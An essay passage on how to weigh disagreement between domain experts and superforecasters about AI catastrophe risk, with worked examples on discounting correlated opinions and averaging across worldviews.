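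It is reasonable to trust a source less because it has often been wrong. But someone who discounts a source only because it disagrees with her can't then count the agreement of the remaining sources as further support. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so neither side can use the results to ignore the other. Skeptics should give the domain experts extra weight on the speed of AI progress, which the experts underestimated by less than the superforecasters did. That result doesn't give concerned experts a reason to disregard superforecasters on whether AI could kill everyone, because neither group has a track record on that question.

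By this standard, both groups in the 2023 project need to explain how they would have responded if leading alignment researchers had changed their minds. Most skeptics would have ignored the change. The median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate to 6%, which places a lot of trust in a few people with no record of predicting catastrophes.

People who read selectively should also read the other side. Helen was entitled to rely on a lenient source because she allowed for its leniency, but she wasn't entitled to ignore what Frank learned from a strict one. The skeptics who spent a median of 80 hours on the project have largely done this reading. A researcher who dismisses the risk without knowing the basic concepts of AI safety still has it to do. A concerned expert who mostly reads about failed safeguards should look for tests that found nothing wrong, including unpublished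 ones. People who have done all this may still disagree, as Helen and Frank would.

An outsider who defers to experts should discount opinions that rest on the same evidence. Ten experts who all rely on the same two sources should count as about two, whether they are worried or reassuring. Suppose she puts the risk at 10% and would halve her odds for each independent reassuring opinion. Ten independent opinions would lower her estimate to 0.01%, but ten that all rely on the same two historical comparisons would lower it only to 2.7%. The experts should apply the same discount to their colleagues' opinions.

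When the disagreement comes from linked premises, each side should ask how sure it is of the worldview that connects them. If six premises each have an 80% chance of being true under the worried worldview and a 40% chance under the relaxed one, the chance of catastrophe is 26% under the first and 0.4% under the second. If a concerned expert and a skeptic each give the other's worldview a 20% chance of being right, the concerned expert's estimate falls from 26% to 21%, and the skeptic's rises from 0.4% to 5.6%.

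The same modesty therefore changes the skeptic's estimate far more, because an average of probabilities depends mostly on the larger one. He could reply that he has already allowed for the other worldview, or that 26% is too high even if the worried experts are broadly right. But if he accepts these figures and wants to keep his estimate below 1%, he must be about 98% sure that the worried experts' worldview is wrong.
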